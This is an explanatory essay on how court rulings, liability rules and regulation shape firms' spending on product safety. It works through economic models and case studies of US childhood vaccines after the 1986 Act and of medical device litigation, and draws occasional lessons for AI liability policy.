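# How court rulings and regulatory signals affect private investment in safer AI

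## How a court ruling or regulatory signal changes a firm's safety spending

The law influences safety spending by makers of dangerous products in two main ways. Courts can order a maker or seller to compensate people injured by a defective product, under product liability law. Regulators can set conditions for selling a product and punish firms that ignore them. Economists have studied both since the 1970s, at first for physical goods. The same questions now come up for software that steers cars, scores job applicants and criminal defendants, or talks with the public.

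A permissive ruling or signal lets firms sell or use a product despite known or suspected flaws, or shields its maker from paying for harm. A restrictive one bars the product, requires proof of safety before use, or makes the maker pay for harm. Either can change a firm's safety investment, meaning the money and staff time it spends on reducing errors and harm, including testing and audits. Whether restrictions raise or lower that investment is an old dispute. A firm that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but a firm that cannot sell a flawed product earns nothing from it and may never get the money or experience to build a better one.

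### The legal terms

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careless. American product liability mixes the two. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, which is a fault in one unit, such as a bad weld. For a design defect, which affects the whole product line, a common test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at reasonable cost. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, observes that this amounts to a negligence rule, since a maker that chose a sensible design owes nothing even when the product injures someone.

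Under premarket review, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has examined and approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs and high-risk medical devices this way. Preemption is the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Because most American injury suits rest on state law, preemption can block them, and a firm whose product has passed federal review may then answer only to the regulator. Without preemption, van der Merwe and colleagues note, complying with regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient.

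### The firm's calculation

Geistfeld sets out the standard model. A firm spends an amount *s* on safety for each unit that it sells. The probability *r(s)* that the unit injures somebody falls as *s* rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the last. An injury costs *L*, so the expected harm per unit is *r(s)L*. A firm that bears all of this harm goes on spending until

1 = −*r′(s)L*,

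which means until the next dollar of safety saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. Beyond that point another dollar saves less than a dollar, and the firm stops. If only a fraction of the harm comes back to the firm, each safety dollar saves it less and it stops sooner. Legal rulings act mainly on that fraction.

In a hypothetical case, a tool causes $1 million of harm a year, and a repair costing $400,000 a year would halve it. The firm's response depends on how much of the harm it must pay for through liability and how much it earns before these costs.

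| Harm returning to the firm | Earnings before these costs | Left if it sells the tool unrepaired | Left if it repairs the tool | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $0.7 million | Ignore |
| 100% | $1.2 million | $0.2 million | $0.3 million | Fix |
| 20% | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | Ignore |
| 100% | $0.7 million | −$0.3 million | −$0.2 million | Exit |

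A firm can respond to a legal signal about a flaw in its product by ignoring the flaw, fixing it or leaving the market. These three basic responses occur in industries as different as vaccines and hiring software. Relabelling falls between ignoring the flaw and fixing it, because the firm adds a warning or narrows the stated use but doesn't change the product.

The repair costs $400,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm, so it saves the firm money only if the firm pays for more than 80% of the harm. A firm earning $700,000 sells the unrepaired tool when its share is below 70%. Above 70% it would lose money, so it withdraws the tool, and no level of strict liability leads it to make the repair. A firm earning $850,000 repairs the tool when its share is between 80% and 90%, and withdraws it above 90%.

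The firm's response also depends on the liability rule. A court applying negligence would probably find it unreasonable to skip a $400,000 repair that prevents $500,000 of harm, but a firm that made the repair would owe nothing for the remaining injuries. The firm earning $700,000 would then repair the tool, keep $300,000 and stay in business, while injured people bore the other $500,000 of harm. Whether that is better than losing the tool depends on how much its users value it beyond the price they pay.

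Buyers can also give firms a reason to invest in safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, show that if buyers can see exactly how risky a product is, a firm takes care even without liability, because buyers subtract the expected harm from what they will pay. Real buyers see much less of the risk. Geistfeld imagines an unsafe product that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a difference that customers could take a very long time to discover from experience. Even well-informed buyers may not make products safe enough. Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, argue that a firm with market power designs for the customer who only just decides to buy, and that if this customer is a light user who faces little risk, the product will be too dangerous for everybody else.

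Some software injures people who did not buy it. An employer pays for a screening program, for example, and a rejected applicant suffers from its mistakes. The applicant cannot offer less for a faulty program, so a liability ruling probably matters more for such software than for a kitchen appliance, whose buyer is usually the one at risk.

### Firms with too little to lose

The calculation assumes that a firm can pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause. Lawyers call these firms judgment-proof. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as a liability of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Such firms take on too many dangerous activities and take too little care with them.

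Shavell also proved that negligence preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does in this situation. Suppose the invented tool has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and the $400,000 repair cuts that chance to 5%. Under strict liability, a firm with $5 million in assets expects to lose $500,000 a year without the repair and $250,000 with it. The repair saves only $250,000, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, the repair ends the firm's liability and saves $500,000, so the firm makes it. On these figures, firms with assets between about $4 million and $8 million repair the tool only under negligence, and firms below $4 million do not repair it under either rule.

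Insurance could cover damages that exceed a firm's assets, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it, since much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Governments can make it compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and to weaken it when they cannot. It also finds that asset requirements may keep out some poorer firms whose activity is worthwhile.

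In 2001, Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that small firms' environmental outcomes then improved substantially and their output fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms with better environmental records. This suggests that some small firms had been polluting because they could not be made to pay for the damage, and that part of the improvement came from firms leaving the industry rather than operating more safely. Liability is limited in the same way for very large companies if the possible harm is large enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that it gives an AI developer no financial reason to guard against a catastrophe whose damages would exceed what the company is worth.

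### The tolerance argument

The case for permissive rulings starts from the firm earning $700,000. Full liability drives it out of the market, and the tool never improves. If courts and regulators leave it alone, it can afford the repair. The tolerance argument generalises from this example to the claim that letting people use flawed systems brings in the money and data that improve them, so strictness now means less safety later. The argument rests on four premises.

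1. Deployment brings the maker money and data.
2. The maker spends some of that money, and uses some of that data, on the flaw.
3. The maker could not get them by safer means.
4. The harm in the meantime is smaller than the later gain.

Sales figures make it easy to check whether a product brings in money. It is harder to check whether it brings in useful data, because a firm learns from a product's use only if somebody records the errors and traces them back to the product. An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so its screening program can run for years without producing evidence of its worst mistakes. Error logs that reach the developers would support the claim that a firm gains useful data, and the lack of any way for users to report failures would count against it.

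The claim that firms spend the proceeds on the flaw is the weakest part of the argument as it stands. In the invented example, the firm that bears 20% of the harm has $1 million left over and would lose $300,000 by repairing the tool. Tolerance gives it the means to fix the flaw and takes away the motive. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, put the point in a small model. A firm uses an old technology and could develop a new one. Each brings an expected profit *b* and injures someone with probability *r*, and an injury costs the firm *H* in legal claims, staff time and reputation. If research effort *x* is the chance of success and costs *x*²/2, the most profitable effort is

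*x* = (*b*new − *b*old) + (*r*old − *r*new)*H*.

More liability raises effort if the new technology is safer than the old one and lowers it if the new one is riskier. If the new technology earns 0.1 more and carries 0.2 less risk, raising liability (*H*) from 0 to 1 increases effort from 0.1 to 0.3. If it carries 0.2 more risk instead, the same increase in liability cuts effort from 0.1 to 0.

Defenders of tolerance can fairly reply that their argument depends on firms running short of money and learning from use, and this firm does neither. The motive to fix the flaw might also come from elsewhere, such as rivals with better products or customers who notice the failures. Budgets, staffing records and version histories could show whether a given firm worked on the flaw after a permissive ruling. If that work grew, and grew more than at firms the ruling did not affect, the premise holds. Years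 of sales of an unchanged product would refute it.

Depending on the product, a firm may have safer alternatives to early public release, such as testing on old records, running a supervised pilot, paying for a trial, or raising money from investors before it has any customers. Rare harms are harder to detect before release. With risks like those in Geistfeld's example, a trial of 1,000 people would most likely produce no injuries from either the safe product or the unsafe one, and only wide use would show the difference. A flaw that careful testing missed and wide use revealed therefore supports the premise that the firm had to expose the public before it could make the improvement. That premise fails if a competitor, or the same firm in a stricter country, made the same improvement without exposing the public first.

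The last premise can be checked with arithmetic, though people seldom do it. Suppose a strict rule would get the hypothetical tool repaired at once, leaving $500,000 of harm a year, while tolerance would mean three years of harm at $1 million a year, followed by a much better tool that causes $100,000 a year. Tolerance adds $1.5 million of harm over the first three years, and the better tool then prevents $400,000 a year. Total harm is therefore lower under tolerance only after nearly seven years from the start, and software often does not stay in use that long. If the strict rule instead led the firm to leave the market, the calculation would also have to include what users lost by going without the tool. Adding up harms also ignores that the people hurt in the early years are not the ones who benefit later.

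### Liability costs and research spending

Critics of American liability law claim that fear of lawsuits reduces useful innovation, an outcome they call a chilling effect. Viscusi and Moore (1993) tested this claim in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, using data on large US manufacturing firms from 1980 to 1984. They compared expected liability costs with research and development (R&D) intensity (research spending relative to a firm's size) and with the introduction of new products.

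They found that higher expected liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low to moderate, and with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes, which is consistent with a legal system that had begun to penalise bad designs.

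Later accounts interpret this work differently. Galasso and Luo take it as evidence that liability, on average, encourages firms to invest in product safety. Viscusi was far more pessimistic in a 2012 essay, writing that neither of two firm-level studies of liability and innovation supported the textbook view that higher liability costs bring safer products. Geistfeld reports that ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s. These readings conflict less than they seem to. An industry at the turning point does more research than it would with no liability, but a further increase in liability would not lead it to do more. The disagreement is mostly about whether to consider the total effect of liability or the effect of an additional dollar of it, and the additional dollar is what matters to a court deciding whether to extend liability.

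Research spending is not the same as safety investment, and a new product may be no safer than the old one. Causation could also run the other way, since new products attract lawsuits. Viscusi found higher liability costs in industries with rapid technological change and granted that "sorting out causality remains difficult". The falling part of the curve does match known cases, though. Viscusi recounts in an encyclopedia entry that the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in a single year successfully defending its contraceptive device Copper-7 against four lawsuits. Searle then dropped the device, which had sales of only $11 million a year. It did so because of the cost of defending the lawsuits, which a safer design might not have lowered.

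### What counts as good evidence

Companies often say that a ruling made them improve a product or forced them to abandon one. They have an interest in making both claims, the first to reassure customers and the second to persuade legislators. Geistfeld considers a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at large public companies the most reliable of its kind because most of those asked replied. More than half of the companies reported adding safety features because of liability concerns, and about 20% reported holding back new products. Both sides of the debate can cite these results, and even honest executives do not know what their firms would have done under a different law.

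Comparing safety before and after a ruling doesn't show what the ruling caused. According to figures Viscusi cites, American motor-vehicle deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008, so almost any rule that a court or regulator adopted in between would seem to have saved lives. It is also hard to tell when a firm's response began. Viscusi and the economist Joni Hersch studied 29 product lawsuits and found that share prices fell on news reports of pending cases, well before any verdict. If managers react as early as investors do, some of the response to a ruling comes before it.

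Difference-in-differences partly separates the effect of a legal change from other changes over the same period. It compares the change in a group affected by the law with the change in a similar, unaffected group. For example, if firms in a state with a new liability law go from 10 safety fixes a year to 16, while similar firms elsewhere go from 10 to 14, the law's estimated effect is two extra fixes a year, rather than the six a before-and-after comparison would give. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel without the law, which researchers check by seeing whether they did so in earlier years. Galasso and Luo have used the method on medical device patents.

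The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the law, and often it isn't. In Texas, where Boomhower's study compares small drillers with large ones, the large firms took over much of the small firms' production. State comparisons can mislead in other ways. Viscusi cites one that attributes 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades to limits on tort liability, but states choose whether to pass such limits, and the death counts include many accidents that involve no defective product. Geistfeld finds the same weakness in several older studies with differing results.

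When a ruling concerns one company's software, a researcher cannot study a large group of firms and usually has no clean comparison. The most useful evidence is then an outsider's tests of the product before and after the ruling, along with documents showing when the firm decided to change it and what other pressures it faced at the time.

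## Childhood vaccines: protection from lawsuits after 1986

In 1986 the US Congress protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from most lawsuits over side effects. The law did not cover other vaccines, so economists have been able to compare the two groups.

### The DTP lawsuits

The trouble began with DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Its pertussis component, the whole killed bacterium, often caused fever and swelling, and parents also blamed it for seizures and lasting brain damage. Whooping cough killed about 4,000 Americans a year before routine vaccination and about a dozen a year afterwards. According to the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), as the disease became rare, the public worried less about it and more about the vaccine.

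Families filed nine product liability suits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that the average sum claimed rose from $10.8 million in 1980 to $46.5 million in 1984. Two of the three American makers stopped selling DTP. The third, Lederle Laboratories, put its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

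Lawsuits were probably not the only reason vaccine makers left the market. The economists Danzon and Pereira studied exits from American vaccine markets and found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed to them. Kim and colleagues add that vaccines were a small market compared with drugs, and that production costs were rising.

Later studies largely failed to confirm that the whole-cell vaccine caused lasting brain damage. If those studies are right, makers faced some liability for harm that more care could not have prevented. Juries could also penalise a maker for following official policy. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) describes two 1984 verdicts based on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different. A maker in that position could protect itself by leaving the market or replacing the blamed vaccine, but not by making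 the existing one more carefully.

### How much of the price was liability

A dose of DTP vaccine cost 12 cents in 1980, according to a congressman's figures in the trade publication Medtech Insight. Lederle's price peaked at $11.40 in 1986. The company's president told a Senate hearing in March 1988 that the price included a charge for expected lawsuits, which the company had just halved to $2.62, the Pink Sheet reported. A new federal levy of $4.56 took effect at the same time, and the price rose by about 25%. These figures imply that a dose cost about $7.80 at the end of 1987, about two-thirds of which was the charge for lawsuits.

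Lederle later cut its list price to $5.41 before the levy, and an executive attributed every reduction to the fall in lawsuits, according to another Pink Sheet report. The company had an incentive to blame litigation, since senators were asking whether its price increases were justified. But the price fell by more than half once the suits declined, which is hard to explain if liability had been a minor cost.

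The economist Richard Manning also attributed the rise in the DTP price largely to liability, in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994). When a maker must compensate the injured, the price of each dose includes a premium for insurance against injury. In *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?* (1996), Manning used the change in liability during the early 1980s to estimate what that insurance was worth to buyers, and concluded that they would have been better off without it. His best estimate is that by 1985 the change had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million. However, reports of injuries were also frightening parents in those years, so the effect of the higher price is hard to separate from the effect of fear.

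### How the 1986 Act works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act set up a compensation programme that does not require proof that the manufacturer was at fault. An injured person or a parent files a claim against the federal government, and an official called a special master decides it, normally within 240 days. The Vaccine Injury Table lists the injuries that each vaccine may cause and how soon they should appear. If an injury matches the Table, the claimant does not have to show that the vaccine caused it, and the government must pay unless it can prove another cause. For other injuries, claimants must prove that the vaccine was the cause.

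Successful claimants receive medical costs, lost earnings and damages for pain and suffering, and the programme pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays lawyers' fees, even when a claim fails, unless the claim was frivolous. A levy on each dose funds the programme. From 1988 to 1992 the levy was $4.56 for DTP, $4.44 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR), 29 cents for oral polio vaccine and 6 cents for a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus alone. Congress replaced these rates in 1997 with a uniform 75 cents. A maker pays the same levy whether its version of a vaccine injures many children or few, so the levy does not reward a safer design.

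Claimants must go through the programme before they can sue for more than $1,000. They may then reject its decision and go to court, but the Act limits what they can win. A maker that followed federal rules is generally protected from punitive damages and from claims that its warnings were inadequate. It also owes nothing for side effects that were "unavoidable" in a properly made and labelled vaccine. Few people sue. According to government figures quoted in *Bruesewitz*, 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards.

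The health secretary decides which injuries the Table lists. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime anti-vaccine activist. He launched an initiative on vaccine injuries in October 2026, as Aboulenein reported in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*.

### Did makers invest more?

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 Act, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for older people's flu shots. The study used difference-in-differences to compare new clinical trials from 1983 to 1999 for the affected diseases with those for up to 26 diseases that the policies did not affect.

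Before the policies, each affected disease averaged about 0.5 new vaccine trials a year. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, and after seven years they also led to new approved vaccines. Trends for the affected and comparison diseases had been similar beforehand, and the result held with several comparison groups. But Finkelstein found no clear effect on animal trials or patents. Established vaccine companies accounted for almost all of the increase in the first three years, which suggests that they were testing vaccine candidates they already had. Protection from lawsuits and higher demand seem to have moved known ideas into testing without producing much new science.

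The estimate pools all three policies, so it does not show what the 1986 Act did by itself. Finkelstein's yearly counts for the four protected products give a rough idea:

| Vaccine | New trials, 1985–87 | New trials, 1988–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | 0 | 14 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0 | 7 |
| Polio | 3 | 3 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 1 | 2 |

The compensation programme began in 1988, and pertussis trials increased that year. The study counts a trial of a combination vaccine once for each disease, so some of the diphtheria and tetanus trials were probably the same trials as the pertussis ones. The number of polio and MMR trials changed little. Finkelstein thinks most of the research that the Act prompted was probably wasteful, because very good vaccines already existed for three of the four products.

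Kim and colleagues isolated the Act's effect using data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. Output of the protected vaccines rose by about 4 million doses a year compared with unprotected ones. The estimated effects on prices and on the number of trials were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Medicare expanded its coverage of certain vaccines, their output rose by as much as 20 million doses a year and companies started about three more trials a year for each. The two studies treat trials of combination vaccines differently, which may explain part of their disagreement, since pertussis vaccines are usually sold in combination. Kim and colleagues also had only four protected products in their data, so they could easily have missed an increase confined to one of them.

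Together, the studies give good evidence that the Act kept vaccines on sale. The evidence that it increased research is weaker and comes mostly from pertussis vaccines.

### Where the safer pertussis vaccine came from

The pertussis trials tested acellular vaccines, which were meant to fix the flaw that led to the lawsuits. These vaccines contain a few purified proteins instead of the whole bacterium, and they cause much less fever and swelling. Japan was the first country to use them. Its government suspended the whole-cell vaccine in 1975 after two infants died following vaccination, and when vaccination resumed, many parents kept their children away. Whooping cough returned and killed about 40 people in 1979. Scientists at Japan's National Institute of Health, a government laboratory, had meanwhile developed an acellular vaccine, and the country switched to it in 1981.

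The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed Lederle's acellular vaccine in December 1991, but only for the booster doses given to older children. The agency needed proof that such vaccines protected infants, who are most likely to die of whooping cough. The US National Institutes of Health paid for large trials in Italy and Sweden, where many children were not receiving any pertussis vaccine, so researchers could use a comparison group. Companies supplied the candidate vaccines and ran other trials. The FDA approved an acellular vaccine for infants in 1996, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended the acellular type over the whole-cell type for all childhood doses in 1997. Wyeth, which had bought Lederle in 1994, stopped making its whole-cell vaccine in 1998.

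These dates partly support the tolerance argument. Protection kept companies in a business they had been leaving, and some of them then tested a better product. But a public laboratory in Japan, which had suspended the flawed vaccine, made the original improvement, and American taxpayers paid for much of the decisive testing. This case therefore contradicts the argument's premise that a maker must keep selling a flawed product to learn how to improve it. Japan's restriction also did harm, since children died of whooping cough before the replacement arrived.

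Companies started 14 pertussis trials just after the compensation programme began, but the Japanese vaccine was already in use by then, so the timing doesn't establish whether the law prompted them. Finkelstein's comparison group controls for advances common to all vaccines, but a breakthrough specific to pertussis would still look like an effect of the law.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) argue in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that where the FDA already demands more safety than lawsuits would, liability raises prices without making products safer. They found that the 1986 Act lowered prices without affecting vaccine safety. This finding counts against both the fear that protected makers would become careless and the hope that protection would make vaccines safer. Either effect is hard to measure, because the national database of suspected vaccine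 injuries dates only from 1990, two years after the programme began.

The acellular vaccine's protection fades faster than that of the whole-cell vaccine, and whooping cough has become more common again. A court deciding in 1990 which design was better would not have known this.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's whole-cell vaccine in April 1992, when she was five months old, and began having seizures within 24 hours. A special master rejected the family's claim. Her parents then sued, alleging that Lederle should have used a safer design. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the Act bars all such suits.

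The case depended on the meaning of the word "unavoidable". Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that any side effect could be avoided by using a different vaccine, so the word must mean unavoidable given the maker's chosen design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that Congress had protected makers only from liability for side effects that could not be avoided at reasonable cost. Under her reading, a family could still win by proving that a feasible alternative would have spared their child without making the vaccine much less effective or more expensive.

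The justices also disagreed about what would lead makers to improve a vaccine. Scalia listed the federal substitutes for lawsuits. The Act directs the health secretary to promote vaccines with fewer side effects, creates a national programme to coordinate research, and requires makers and doctors to report suspected injuries. The FDA can withdraw a licence if a vaccine proves unsafe. Scalia doubted that juries could compare designs sensibly, and asked whether an alternative design would need FDA approval, whether approval abroad would be enough, or whether it could exist only in a laboratory. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer warned that juries would overrule experts and that makers might leave the market again.

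Sotomayor answered that none of these measures requires a company to improve its vaccines. The FDA judges the vaccines that companies submit and does not consider whether a better one is possible. It can revoke a licence when a vaccine is unsafe, but not merely because a safer one could be made. Most childhood vaccines have only one or two makers, so competition is weak too. She wrote that this left a system of "only carrots and no sticks". She also pointed out that decades of design suits against prescription drug makers had not caused shortages. Vaccine makers may be more vulnerable to such suits, however, since they had already left the market once.

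The history of DTP does not fit either account neatly. Public research and official recommendations led the United States to replace the whole-cell vaccine, as Scalia's argument would predict, but about 15 years after Japan did. The switch also doesn't clearly show what makers do when they are fully protected from design suits. In 1987 Lederle's president asked Congress to amend the Act so that makers that had followed federal rules could not lose such suits, which suggests that the company did not think it was fully protected. As late as 2008, Georgia's highest court read the Act as allowing some design claims. Design suits were therefore still possible when makers switched to acellular vaccines, and may have added to the pressure to switch.

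### What a bare shield would lack

The Act exchanged protection from lawsuits for several public commitments, including a fund to compensate injured people. Under a law that copied only the protection, injured people would bear their own losses. Congress has already given makers of products used against epidemics a broader immunity that expressly covers design. People who blame a Covid-19 vaccine for an injury cannot use the 1986 fund, as CBS News explained in *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*.

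Vaccines also have an unusually well-informed and powerful buyer. The government purchases at least half of the childhood doses given each year, according to Finkelstein, and its recommendations largely determine what doctors use. When its advisers began to prefer the acellular vaccine in 1997, a company that kept the old design stood to lose most of its sales. The larger response to Medicare coverage found by Kim and colleagues suggests that this buyer may influence investment more than protection from lawsuits does.

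Makers and doctors must also report suspected vaccine injuries, and the government monitors patient records with the help of large health plans, so regulators and researchers can discover harm even if nobody sues. Makers of high-risk medical devices gained protection from many state lawsuits in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) without a comparable fund. A law that shielded AI developers would need its own equivalents of the fund, the buyer and the reporting duty, because immunity alone provides none of them.

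## Medical devices: lawsuits, immunity and lighter review compared

American device makers answer to the FDA before they sell a product and to the courts if it injures somebody. Since the 1980s, Congress, the FDA and the courts have changed these rules several times, usually for only some devices. Researchers have therefore been able to compare devices affected by a change with similar unaffected ones.

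The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, needs premarket approval based on scientific evidence, including clinical studies. The maker of a Class II device, such as an X-ray machine, usually has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Most Class I devices need no review, though manufacturers must register their factories. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms that put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

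A device's class also affects whether an injured patient can sue. In the early 1990s, many courts treated FDA clearance of a Class II device as a bar to state lawsuits. The Supreme Court weakened that protection in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), reasoning that finding a new device equivalent to an older one is not a federal judgment that it is safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Court ruled 8–1 that premarket approval preempts most state claims. Supporters of the rule argue that the FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients, while a jury sees only the injured patient. Since *Riegel*, makers of Class III devices have rarely had to pay for harm caused by an FDA-approved design.

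### Why a supplier with small profits withdrew

In the 1980s Vitek made the leading American jaw-joint replacement. The FDA approved it in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but after several years implants began to break up and damage the surrounding bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against using any more, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy that June. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants.

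*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes what this cost DuPont. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. It faced 651 lawsuits from patients in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million. That is about $61,000 a lawsuit, equal to DuPont's revenue from more than a million implants.

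American courts had long protected suppliers of sound raw materials, since a company that sells a polymer to carmakers and textile mills cannot know how every buyer will use it. DuPont won its cases under this doctrine but still had to pay to defend them, and it stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after silicone breast implants led to a similar wave of suits. In a survey commissioned by the device industry's trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they named product liability as the main reason.

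Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why the suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose the most that each implant maker will pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between zero and $1. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents and selling to half of them. If each sale also brings an expected legal cost of 50 cents, the best price is 75 cents, and only a quarter of them buy. When the expected legal cost reaches $1, no price covers it, so the supplier stops selling to them. The actual suppliers gave up very little by leaving, because implants brought in only about 0.005% as much revenue as the polymers' other uses.

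Some suppliers that stayed in the market asked implant makers to cover their legal costs. They also demanded proof of insurance, because Vitek's bankruptcy had shown that a small firm's promise to pay might be worth little. But writing such contracts with many small customers was expensive compared with the profit, and after 1990 neither side knew how large the risk was. DuPont could not reduce the risk by making the implants safer, because it had not designed them, but it could leave the market at little cost.

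Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would reflect the shortage of materials rather than the failure of those two products. Patenting in the two groups moved together before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap was about four times as wide in 1995 as in 1990, which fits a gradual withdrawal of suppliers. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half on one estimate. Patenting of the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont, whose research depended on its many other customers.

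Vitek's failure might also have reduced implant research by frightening patients or making implant makers fear lawsuits of their own. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American inventors with foreign ones, who faced the same courts when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials abroad. American implant patenting fell significantly more, which supports the supply explanation, though foreign firms also had home markets where American fears and lawsuits mattered less. Companies may also have moved research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap between the two, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this accounts for at most 17% of it.

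Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempts material suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, but other things also changed in that period, so the comparison is only illustrative. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. Their figure does not subtract any injuries the missing devices would have caused, and the study did not measure safety. It does suggest that liability is likely to reduce innovation without improving safety when a large supplier earns little from a risky use of its product, cannot control that use, and is the only party with enough money to be worth suing. The same may be true when small firms build on a large company's AI model.

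### Doctors' liability and the demand for devices

Liability can also create a market for safer devices. A surgeon who fears a malpractice suit has an incentive to buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely. Many American states have weakened that incentive by capping damages for pain and suffering.

Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, tracked medical device patents by inventors in each state from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed caps on malpractice damages, some more than once. Device patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in place, or about four fewer patents a year for a typical state, which produced 28 without a cap. Most of the fall came after five years, a plausible delay for research projects.

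The pattern across medical specialties supports the authors' explanation. Patenting fell mainly in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and barely changed in dentistry and optics, where they seldom do. Patenting of non-medical measuring instruments did not change, so the fall was probably not part of a wider decline in a state's research. Most of the caps also covered injury suits in general, which makes it less likely that legislators were reacting to trends in medical technology.

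Why the effect was local is less clear. Companies sell devices nationally, so a cap in one state should reduce research slightly everywhere rather than mostly in that state. Galasso and Luo found that practising doctors who invent devices accounted for a sizable part of the fall. Those doctors may respond to the needs and risks of their own practice. If so, the 14% figure reflects how inventors in one state react to local law and is a poor guide to what a national cap would do.

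Losing these patents may not have harmed patients much. In the paper's model, doctors who fear lawsuits buy some low-risk devices that do patients little good and avoid some riskier devices that would help patients a lot. A cap makes both less common. The data partly fit this account, since the fall was significant only among patents of middling importance, judged by how often later patents cited them. However, the study covers inventions rather than injuries, so it cannot show whether patients in states with caps were treated less safely.

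### Lawsuits against 45 device makers

Lawsuits against the companies that design devices had a different effect from those against DuPont. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024, published in a journal in 2026) covers 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. It examines mass lawsuits, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar cases together. The firms faced 215,483 such cases, which involved 16 of the firms and only 28 of the 2,089 product categories in the data.

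The measure of innovation was whether a firm applied to the FDA to sell a new device in a given category in a given year. In categories that drew lawsuits, the sued firms applied in about 37% of the years without active litigation. While the suits continued, that rate fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. A typical mass lawsuit lasted about seven years, and applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after it ended. Applications from other firms selling the same kind of device fell by about half as much. Other kinds of device, even closely related ones, showed no slowdown, and defendants introduced slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty.

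The lawsuits encouraged safety research but delayed the products that could have used it. The sued firms kept up their research and filed more patents during the litigation, and a larger share of those patents concerned safety. Galasso and Luo think the firms held back new products because plaintiffs' lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, so defence lawyers advise caution about changing a product in the middle of a case. People in the industry told the researchers the same thing. Design time could explain some of the delay, but not why applications for new products stayed low throughout both long and short lawsuits and recovered only once they ended. Galasso and Luo suggest that a fixed timetable for mass litigation would shorten the delay.

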